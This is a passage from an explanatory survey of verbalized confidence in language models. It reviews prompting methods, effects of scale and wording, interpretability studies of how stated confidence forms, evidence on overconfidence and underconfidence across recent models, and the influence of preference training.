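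The benefit can depend on the number of guesses. ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.132 with two guesses and fell further with four. On TriviaQA, two guesses lowered it from 0.068 to 0.050, but four gave 0.054.

The Top-K prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 100% or less, even though they should when only one answer can be right. Totals can exceed this limit when models judge answers one at a time. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, the average total for the four options ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the confidence measure, when the options appeared in the model's turn, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's message. Top-K at least places the competing answers side by side in one reply.

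Lu and colleagues credit their Vanilla prompt to Tian and colleagues, whose basic prompt asks for one best guess. Lu and colleagues' version asks for all possible answers, with a confidence from 0.0 to 1.0 for each. In one of their examples, the question is where Martin Luther King Jr. grew up, and the evidence gives his places of birth and death. The model answers Atlanta at 0.8 and Memphis at 0.2, much as it might with a Top-K prompt.

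Unlike in Top-K, the model decides how many answers to list, and the lower-ranked answers appear to count in the calibration scores instead of being dropped. Many of the questions also have several right answers, so the confidences can properly add up to more than 1. Even so, the model has just listed alternatives, which Vanilla prompting is supposed to avoid, so Lu and colleagues' Vanilla results may already include some of the benefit of Top-K.

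Multi-Step prompting takes a different approach and asks for confidence in each part of the reasoning. The model breaks the problem into steps and states a confidence $C_i$ for each. Xiong and colleagues multiply these to get the confidence in the final answer:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i.$$

Multiplying five step confidences of 0.9 gives $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A model that would have stated 90% for the whole answer can therefore end up with a much lower number, even if it states at least 90% for every step.

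The product is the probability that every step is right if each $C_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is right given that the earlier ones are. It can understate the probability that the answer is right, because an answer can be right despite a faulty step. It also depends on how many steps the model divides its reasoning into. Ten steps at 0.9 give 0.35 and five give 0.59, though the longer argument may be no weaker.

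Multiplying the step confidences therefore lowers the overall confidence whether or not the model has detected a problem. For GPT-3.5, Multi-Step had a lower ECE than CoT on professional law questions (0.27 versus 0.37) but a higher ECE on GSM8K (0.22 versus 0.10).

### How the answer scale changes the result

Xiong and colleagues ask for a percentage, while Lu and colleagues ask for a decimal from 0.0 to 1.0. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, but a model generates different tokens for "95%" and "0.95".

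Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied the effect of the scale by changing its limits and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 from GSM8K and 817 from TruthfulQA. Each prompt asked for a whole number between a lower limit $l$, labeled "no confidence at all", and an upper limit $u$, labeled "absolute certainty". They converted each reply $c$ to a number between 0 and 1:

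$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - l}{u - l}.$$

One experiment varied how many numbers the model could choose from and included a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. The table shows averages of Dai and Wang's results, with ECE for the six main models and the M-ratio for all seven.

| Scale | ECE | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

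The 0–20 scale did best on both measures, and it beat the usual 0–100 scale for every model. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across scales, so the difference comes from the confidence numbers rather than the answers. Dai and Wang recommend 0–20 as an alternative to 0–100.

The advantage of the 0–20 scale may be smaller than it looks in the table. On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, which makes ECE sensitive to where the bins begin and end. For two models tested on MMLU, most of the apparent improvement disappears with equal-size bins. Moving GPT-5.2 from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered its ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal-size bins. For Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal-width bins and from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal-size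 bins.

The M-ratios are also hard to interpret. Dai and Wang calculate $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from the same confidence numbers, which Cacioli rejects. For meta-$d'$, they count a reply as confident if $\hat{c}$ is above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.9. On a 0–5 scale, only a 5 passes that cutoff, while on a 0–20 scale both 19 and 20 do. This change in what counts as confident could explain part of the difference between scales.

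Dai and Wang's other experiments show more clearly that models don't adapt well to the scale they are given. When they raised the lower limit from 0 to 60, a reply of 90 should have meant a confidence of 0.75 rather than 0.90. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered only about 3 of the 40 points available, whereas a model that understood the new scale would have spread its replies across the whole range. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.16, and the smaller Qwen3 model's rose from 0.17 to 0.24. Raising the lower limit to 20 made little difference.

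The models preferred round numbers even when the scale had unusual limits. On a scale from 0 to 73, about one whole number in five is a multiple of 5, but multiples of 5 made up 77% of GPT-5.2's replies and 83% of the smaller Qwen3's. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies, depending on the model, were clearly outside the permitted range.

Dai and Wang tested only whole-number scales, so their results don't show how much it matters that Lu and colleagues used decimals. They also left open whether the best scale depends on the elicitation method, such as whether it differs between CoT and Vanilla prompting.

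### How the wording changes the result

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, a benchmark study of several models, datasets and prompts, concludes that the reliability of the scores depends strongly on how the model is asked for them. Changes in procedure, such as asking for several guesses, seem to matter more than small changes in wording.

*Look It Up* (2025) compared two phrasings of the same request on 100 questions. In one, the model had to rate its confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it had to give a confidence score in that range with its answer. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, with or without web search.

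*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) separately reworded the request for an answer and the request for confidence, using four sets of factual questions. The confidence numbers correlated at 0.99 on average when the request for an answer changed and at 0.91 when the request for confidence changed. Adding verbal expressions of confidence to the prompt had more effect than changing the scale or individual words. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable than larger ones.

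Giving the model a persona also has little effect. Xiong and colleagues began the CoT prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". The ECE was 0.274 for the confident version and 0.281 for the cautious one. When Dai and Wang asked GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, its M-ratio on the 0–100 scale went from 0.94 to 0.93. Reversing the labels, so that the lowest number meant certainty, lowered the ratio to 0.91.

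Two wordings can produce highly correlated confidences and still differ in calibration. If one wording raised every confidence by exactly 10 points, the correlation would be 1, but the ECE of a model that was already overconfident in every bin would typically rise by about 0.10. That increase is larger than many of the differences in ECE between Vanilla prompting, CoT and self-probing in Lu and colleagues' main table.

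## How the model produces the number

How much the text before the confidence number matters depends partly on when the model computes its confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested two hypotheses about this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer as it produces it, stores the result and retrieves it when prompted for a number.

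Telling these apart requires looking inside the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at that token's position. Through attention, each position can take in information from earlier positions but not from later ones. So if a prompt gives a question, an answer, and then a request for confidence, any confidence signal in the activations just after the answer must have formed without information from the request.

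### Evidence for a stored evaluation

Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Gemma first answered TriviaQA questions, getting 77% of them right. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt and asked Gemma to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. The labels were reasonably informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

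The two positions that matter most are the newline right after the answer, where Gemma could store an evaluation, and the colon at the end of the prompt, after which it writes its label.

The first experiment used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs. To build the pattern, the researchers took Gemma's average activations for the 25 answers it had rated highest and subtracted the average for the 25 it had rated lowest. All 50 answers were right, so the pattern couldn't reflect correctness. Adding it at the newline raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. When the researchers steered at the final colon instead, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the signal moves from the newline to the colon. Steering the token just after the newline had no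 effect.

For activation patching, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, so that Gemma no longer had access to the answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 brought back about 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token brought back none.

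Researchers tested whether the newline holds only the content of the answer or also an evaluation of it by copying newline activations from one question to another. The stated confidence fell when a question with a high-confidence answer received activations from a question with a low-confidence one, and it rose in the reverse swap. These shifts were larger than those caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just content.

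The last experiment blocked attention between chosen positions, with a short prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10% of the digits, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the colon from attending to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect appeared in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

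Together, these results are strong evidence against the final colon computing confidence from scratch, but weaker evidence that the newline holds most of the information the model uses. In the longer prompt with ten labels, blocking every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of the labels, and 40% still changed when only the newline could attend to it. Other tokens after the answer must also draw on it directly. Many of them belong to the request for confidence, so part of the evaluation may still happen after the request begins. Kumaran and colleagues consider cached retrieval the main route but not the only one.

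The experiments also leave some doubt about whether the evaluation forms while the model is answering, because Gemma was reading answers it had written earlier under a different prompt. Kumaran and colleagues point out that activations depend only on the preceding text, so writing an answer and reading it back should produce the same activations. But this requires the preceding text to be the same in both cases, and a Vanilla prompt normally mentions confidence before the model answers.

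In their data, Gemma gave confidence labels to the same answers twice, first when it answered, under instructions that came before the question, and again later. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.63, so they shared only about 40% of their variance even though the question, the answer and the model were the same.

The newline played a similar role when the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, used math or multiple-choice questions, or tested the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was less clear in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the newline worked, but replacing its activations with an average didn't disrupt the confidence labels. Information about confidence had built up along the written reasoning, and the model could probably use that too.

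### What the evaluation adds to token probabilities

Gemma's stated confidence does not appear to be just a readout of its token probabilities, which predict it poorly. Kumaran and colleagues summarized the token probabilities of each answer in six ways, including their average, minimum and variance. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

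Steering the position just before the answer, which produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, also had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model generates the answer in one computation and evaluates how well it fits the question in another.

However, the extra information may not be about correctness. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). The 38% could include anything that affects the confidence Gemma states, such as a tendency to give high labels on familiar topics.

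### Information about correctness that doesn't reach the number

A model's activations can contain much more information about correctness than its stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model got 57% of them right but gave near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its replies, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli also trained linear probes, which predict correctness from a weighted sum of activations. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

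A probe learns from questions with known answers, so its success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. For example, Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from positions where steering had no effect.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer one explanation for why a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect the information. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. One prompt asked only for an answer, and they used it to train a probe to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts. A second prompt asked the model to state, without solving the problem, how confident it was that it could, and they used it to train a probe to predict that stated confidence.

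Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. If the two directions were the same, activations that indicated a likely error would also lower the stated confidence. The cosine of the angle between the directions measures their similarity, and is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Both probes worked fairly well, explaining 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

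The confidence direction affects how much confidence the models state. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's mean confidence on math problems was 45%. Steering it along a similar direction moved that mean to as low as 18% and as high as 86%.

Two signals can be related even when their directions are perpendicular, because activations along those directions can still rise and fall together across questions. Miao and Ungar partly addressed this by comparing sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random sets.

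They also report that asking for confidence and a solution in one prompt makes the mismatch worse, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". They recalculated the two directions by comparing average activations, and the cosine between them reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. However, their combined prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The result therefore doesn't show that written reasoning harms a confidence rating that follows it, as in CoT prompting.

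### Components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA (questions about facts of varying popularity), MMLU and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and, in the next turn, rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99.

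In a test they call truth injection, researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with the true ones and left the rest of the dialogue unchanged. To measure the effect, they compared how strongly the model favored high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30) when it was about to state its confidence.

The true answer raised the model's confidence in some cases and lowered it in others. Zhao and colleagues searched for the relevant components using cases where the model had been confidently wrong and the true answer sharply lowered its confidence. They estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the drop.

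The components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across question sets. In Qwen, nearly all were MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. In Llama, they also included attention heads, which move information between positions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers on PopQA and NQOpen.

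A control experiment by Zhao and colleagues changes how one should interpret the design. For Qwen on PopQA, they replaced the model's wrong answer with something other than the correct one. The examples below are for a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 |
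| Another wording of the true answer | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Even a nonsensical answer lowered confidence about as much as the correct answer did. These components seem to raise confidence in the model's own answer, whether or not it is right. Other parts of the model may still be sensitive to correctness. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on cases where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different set of components that included none of the original top ten.

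### Whether steering improved discrimination

Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence. For each component, they calculated $v$, the average difference between its activations with the model's own wrong answer and with the true answer in its place. They subtracted a multiple of it from the component's activations $h$:

$$\hat{h} = h - \alpha v.$$

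On PopQA, this lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020 with $\alpha = 0.6$. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, where the best results lowered ECE from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama.

$\alpha$ and $v$ are the same for every question, so the intervention adds no information about which answers are wrong. It could reduce ECE just by lowering all the numbers. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores help show how much of the improvement required better discrimination.

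Steering lowered Qwen's Brier score on PopQA from 0.430 to 0.130. Its mean confidence before steering was 66%, which together with an ECE of 0.492 implies an accuracy of about 17%. A fixed confidence of 17% for every answer would score $0.17 \times 0.83 = 0.141$, which is about 96% of the improvement. The steered confidences score only 0.011 better than that, so they still separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. On MMLU, where Qwen got 62.5% right, steering lowered the Brier score from 0.310 to 0.263, but a fixed confidence of 62.5% would score better, at 0.234.

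Llama's large fall in ECE didn't require better discrimination either. Platt scaling, which adjusts every confidence number using the same curve and keeps their order, lowered Llama's ECE on half of the PopQA questions from 0.568 to 0.008. The steering results are good evidence that these components raise stated confidence, but not that removing the inflation makes a model better at recognizing its errors.

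Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then steered the model's stated confidence toward it. On math problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Because the target varies by question, the method could also improve discrimination, but they don't report AUROC. Any improvement would come from a probe they had trained on the model's measured accuracy. The reported confidence for each question was an average over 50 replies.

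### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

A model's stated confidence can be inflated and still be related to its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They recorded each model's token confidence in its choice and, in a separate step, its stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

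GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. In all four models, lower stated confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence and question difficulty. Stated confidence was nevertheless worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so stated confidence contained information related to the models' choices that token confidence did not.

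The researchers also steered Gemma from low to high confidence, which lowered its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is causal evidence about the model's internal confidence, but less direct evidence about the confidence it states. They built the steering pattern by comparing cases where Gemma's best answer had a much higher token probability than the abstain option with cases where the two probabilities were closer. The pattern may therefore partly represent a preference for answering over abstaining.

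Models also don't treat a confidence threshold as a strict rule. The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given percentage. Their fitted model of its behavior implies that when GPT-4o's token confidence is 80%, it would abstain half the time at a threshold of only 46%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

### How far the accounts conflict

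Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, whereas Miao and Ungar and Zhao and colleagues describe it as largely detached from correctness. The studies asked for confidence in different situations:

| Study | Models | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small 24B | A finished answer, shown in a new prompt |
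| Miao and Ungar | Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7–8 billion parameters | Its chance of solving a problem it hadn't yet answered |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3B, Qwen 3B and 7B | Its own answer from the previous turn |

Miao and Ungar's results are barely relevant to cached retrieval, because their models had no finished answer to evaluate when they stated their confidence. The separation Miao and Ungar found also can't be complete in every model, since Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

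Zhao and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with cached retrieval. The components they found act at the last token before the number, mostly in the middle and later layers. A model could therefore store a partly informative evaluation just after the answer, then inflate the number when it retrieves that evaluation. Cacioli likewise interprets the three studies as showing that the model fails to read out information it has.

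Another possibility is that the stored evaluation is already inflated. The swap experiment shows that the newline carries confidence, but not that this confidence is realistic. None of these studies measured inflation at both the newline and the final token of the same model, which would be necessary to find out where it enters.

They also didn't compare Vanilla prompting, CoT and self-probing. Kumaran and colleagues' main prompt resembles self-probing in a new session, and Zhao and colleagues' resembles self-probing in the same dialogue. Both prompts leave out the reasoning that normally comes before the number. Only the tests on Magistral included written reasoning, and the confidence signal was spread more widely in those tests. A mechanism found with one of these prompts may therefore work differently with another, even in the same model.

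## Systematic overconfidence

Overconfidence is systematic when the signed gap is consistently positive across questions, tasks and models. Lu and colleagues argue that overconfidence is inherent in language models. Their argument requires it to be systematic, because an inherent tendency should appear in most models on most tasks.

A single confident mistake is not evidence of systematic overconfidence, and even finding that a large share of a model's mistakes are confident proves little. The imaginary model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time makes all its mistakes confidently, yet the signed gap between its confidence and accuracy is zero.

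Saturation, the crowding of stated confidence onto a few high values, produces overconfidence only when accuracy is lower than the stated confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, for its confidence on two kinds of task. Its mean confidence was 97.9% on a quiz about charts and tables, where it got 97.1% right, and 98.5% on questions about a folder of financial documents, where it got only 82.9% right. Its confidence was saturated on both tasks, but it was clearly overconfident only on the documents.

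A model can also be overconfident without saturation. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each before trying. On the 87 problems that turned out to be open and clearly stated, the probabilities ran from about 50% to 90%, and nearly half were below 60%. The mean was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%.

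The selection of problems probably explains part of that 51-point gap, because problems on which the model overestimated its chances were more likely to pass the 50% cutoff than those on which it underestimated them. The probabilities were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714.

### Early models and recent open models

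The idea that language models are overconfident when they state a probability comes largely from tests of models released up to 2023. Xiong and colleagues measured these averages over eight sets of questions with Vanilla prompting:

| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

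Most of the stated confidence values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but on the GSM8K math problems, accuracy was well below confidence at each level. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro used a measure that does show direction and found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2 were overconfident most of the time.

ECE fell as the models became more accurate, but a more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. Lu and colleagues compared four models that answered knowledge-graph questions without any evidence from the graph. They measured accuracy with F1, which is higher when a model lists more of the right answers and fewer wrong ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had F1 scores of 43.3 to 44.6 and ECEs of 0.239 to 0.277. Gemini-2.5-flash had the best F1, 51.8, and the worst ECE, 0.414. It gave full confidence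 to about 80% of its predictions, and only about 60% of those were right. These predictions alone contribute roughly $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ to its ECE.

Lu and colleagues conclude that all four models are systematically overconfident. The gaps are large, but this comparison seems to cover only one question set, WebQSP, so it can't show that the overconfidence recurs across tasks.

Errors in an answer key can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples of an overconfident error, GPT-3.5-turbo was asked where George W. Bush lived as a child. Given evidence from SubgraphRAG, it answered Midland with a confidence of 1.0. The key accepts only New Haven, where Bush was born, but he spent much of his childhood in Midland, Texas, so the model's answer was right. If the key contains many such errors, the models' true accuracy is higher than measured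 and their signed gaps are smaller.

Saturation is still common in small open models. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each problem in a math set from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered near the top of the scale even for wrong answers.

They call this distribution the "confidence prior" because it comes before the calibration training they study. The models had already been trained beyond pretraining, so the distribution doesn't show what pretraining alone produces. It also doesn't measure the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, because a model that solved nearly all the problems could have the same distribution without being overconfident.

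In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The instruction-tuned models had an average ECE of 0.287. Across all the models, stated confidence had an average correlation of only 0.135 with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

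### Frontier models in 2026

Results for the most capable recent models are much more mixed. The figures below are all for verbalized confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written themselves and kept private. ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was one of the newest Google models in the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.141, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had an ECE of 0.069. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points between the two, so it can explain little of the improvement.

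Calibration error also varied widely among 19 language models that labeled texts for social science research. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the median ECE across tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. It was above 0.157 for each of the other 16 models.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) shows the direction of the error, which neither set of ECEs does. Most of the models in its June group were overconfident. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a mean confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%, a gap of 29 points. In the July group, the gap was +0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.8 for Kimi K3 and −5.7 for Claude Fable 5.

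Sánchez's tests also included two of these models, so each can be compared across tasks. The table gives mean confidence minus accuracy in percentage points. The last three rows are calculated from Sánchez's results.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-generated portraits | 0 | −6 |
| Reading charts and tables | +1 | −8 |
| Answering from a few relevant documents | +16 | +2 |
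| Answering the same questions from a full folder | +19 | +8 |

The gap was larger on the document questions for both models, partly because mean confidence can't exceed 100%. A model that gets 97% of the chart questions right can't be overconfident by more than 3 points on them. An easy test can therefore hide overconfidence that would show up on a harder one.

The difference between the two models is harder to explain this way. With only the relevant documents, Fable 5 was right somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (89% against 83%) but stated lower confidence (92% against 98%). Fable 5 stated confidence below 90% for 26 of its 123 answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

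The document results come from only 41 questions, each asked three times, and the automatic marker rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as a date written differently from the one in the key. When Sánchez made it accept more equivalent formats, 46 of 1,468 answers from six models changed from wrong to right. That would reduce the average gap by about 3 points, which isn't enough to eliminate GPT-5.6 Sol's gap unless most of the corrections were to its answers.

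A signed gap can shrink because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it becomes less confident. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides evidence of both. It covers 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions and mainly reports AUROC, which ranged from 0.498 to 0.806, so it doesn't show how many of the models are overconfident. But Cacioli also checked how an older model's successor did on the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence.

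Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had confidently answered wrong, but it was not much better at reporting lower confidence when it was wrong. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's. On questions that only Gemma 4 got wrong, its mean confidence was 90.8%.

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered only 35% of the questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently gotten wrong. On the rest, mean confidence fell from 89.1% for Opus 4.1 to 81.2% for Opus 4.5. Confidence also fell by about 8 points on those Opus 4.5 got right, so much of the change may have been a general reduction in stated confidence. But a uniform reduction couldn't have raised AUROC, which increased from 0.708 for Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5.

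### Underconfidence

Like Fable 5, several other recent models understated their accuracy. On the portraits, GPT-5.5 was underconfident by 6.8 points, Grok 4.3 by 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.3. On Sánchez's chart quiz, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had a mean confidence of 89.9% and got 96.1% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by 13.5 points on the same quiz, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

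In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of a particular word from a well-known text, and "unknowable" questions, such as what color a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner was on April 1, 2026.

The better models usually stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, which is the expected accuracy of a random guess among four options, but they were right much more often. They may have found clues in the options. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess, so a model that recognized it was guessing could have copied the number without estimating how good its guess was. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most overconfident model overall, was slightly underconfident on these questions.

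### Imitation of human writing

Xiong and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that models imitate the way people state confidence. People tend to use high, round numbers, and the text that models learn from contains many examples of this.

Imitation is a good explanation for the multiples of five, which Dai and Wang found even on scales where round numbers had no special meaning. It explains the size of the gap less well, because copying the numbers people use would make a model overconfident only if its accuracy were lower than those numbers imply.

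The best evidence on imitation would come from base models, which have only learned to continue text. The base models that Zhang and colleagues tested had an average ECE of 0.191, and the smaller ones often gave ratings of 8 or 10. This suggests part of the problem exists before instruction tuning. However, each base model saw two worked examples with confidence scores before it answered, and Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of scores changes the ratings. The models may have been imitating those examples instead of their training text.

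### Preference training

There is stronger evidence that training on human preferences raises stated confidence. In this kind of training, a reward model learns to score replies, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. If people preferred reply $y_c$ to reply $y_r$ for the prompt $x$, the reward model $R$ learns by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr),$$

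where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. Nothing in it checks whether a stated confidence matches the quality of the answer.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor high confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each reply, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even for replies that people had rejected.

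Leng and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B with versions of the same language models that had gone through preference training. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the preference-trained versions gave a narrower range of confidence scores, mostly at the top of the scale.

The reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can't directly explain why calibration got worse in Leng and colleagues' own runs of standard preference training. The prompts in those runs didn't ask for confidence, so the reward model had few if any scores to favor. The language model may have learned to sound assured in general and carried this over to the scores it gives, but Leng and colleagues didn't test this.

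Their intervention is better evidence of a cause. They retrained the reward model to favor high confidence scores on good replies and low ones on bad replies, then used it to train the language model on prompts that included some asking for confidence. The resulting model was better calibrated than one trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. The reward model can therefore affect stated confidence, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

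Compared with standard preference training, the retrained reward model lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 points. Accuracy also rose by 2.7 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, the rise in accuracy could account for up to 2.7 points of the drop in ECE.

Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found that average ECE was higher in tuned models (0.287) than in base models (0.191). But in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that instruction tuning consistently improved the calibration of verbalized confidence on multiple-choice questions in several languages. "Instruction-tuned" can refer to models with or without preference training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of preference training as well as Leng and colleagues' does. Preference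 training doesn't make overconfidence inevitable, since commercial models usually undergo it and some now have gaps near zero.

### Rewards and tests that ignore confidence

Developers also train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 whether it says it is 60% confident, says it is 100% confident or doesn't state its confidence.

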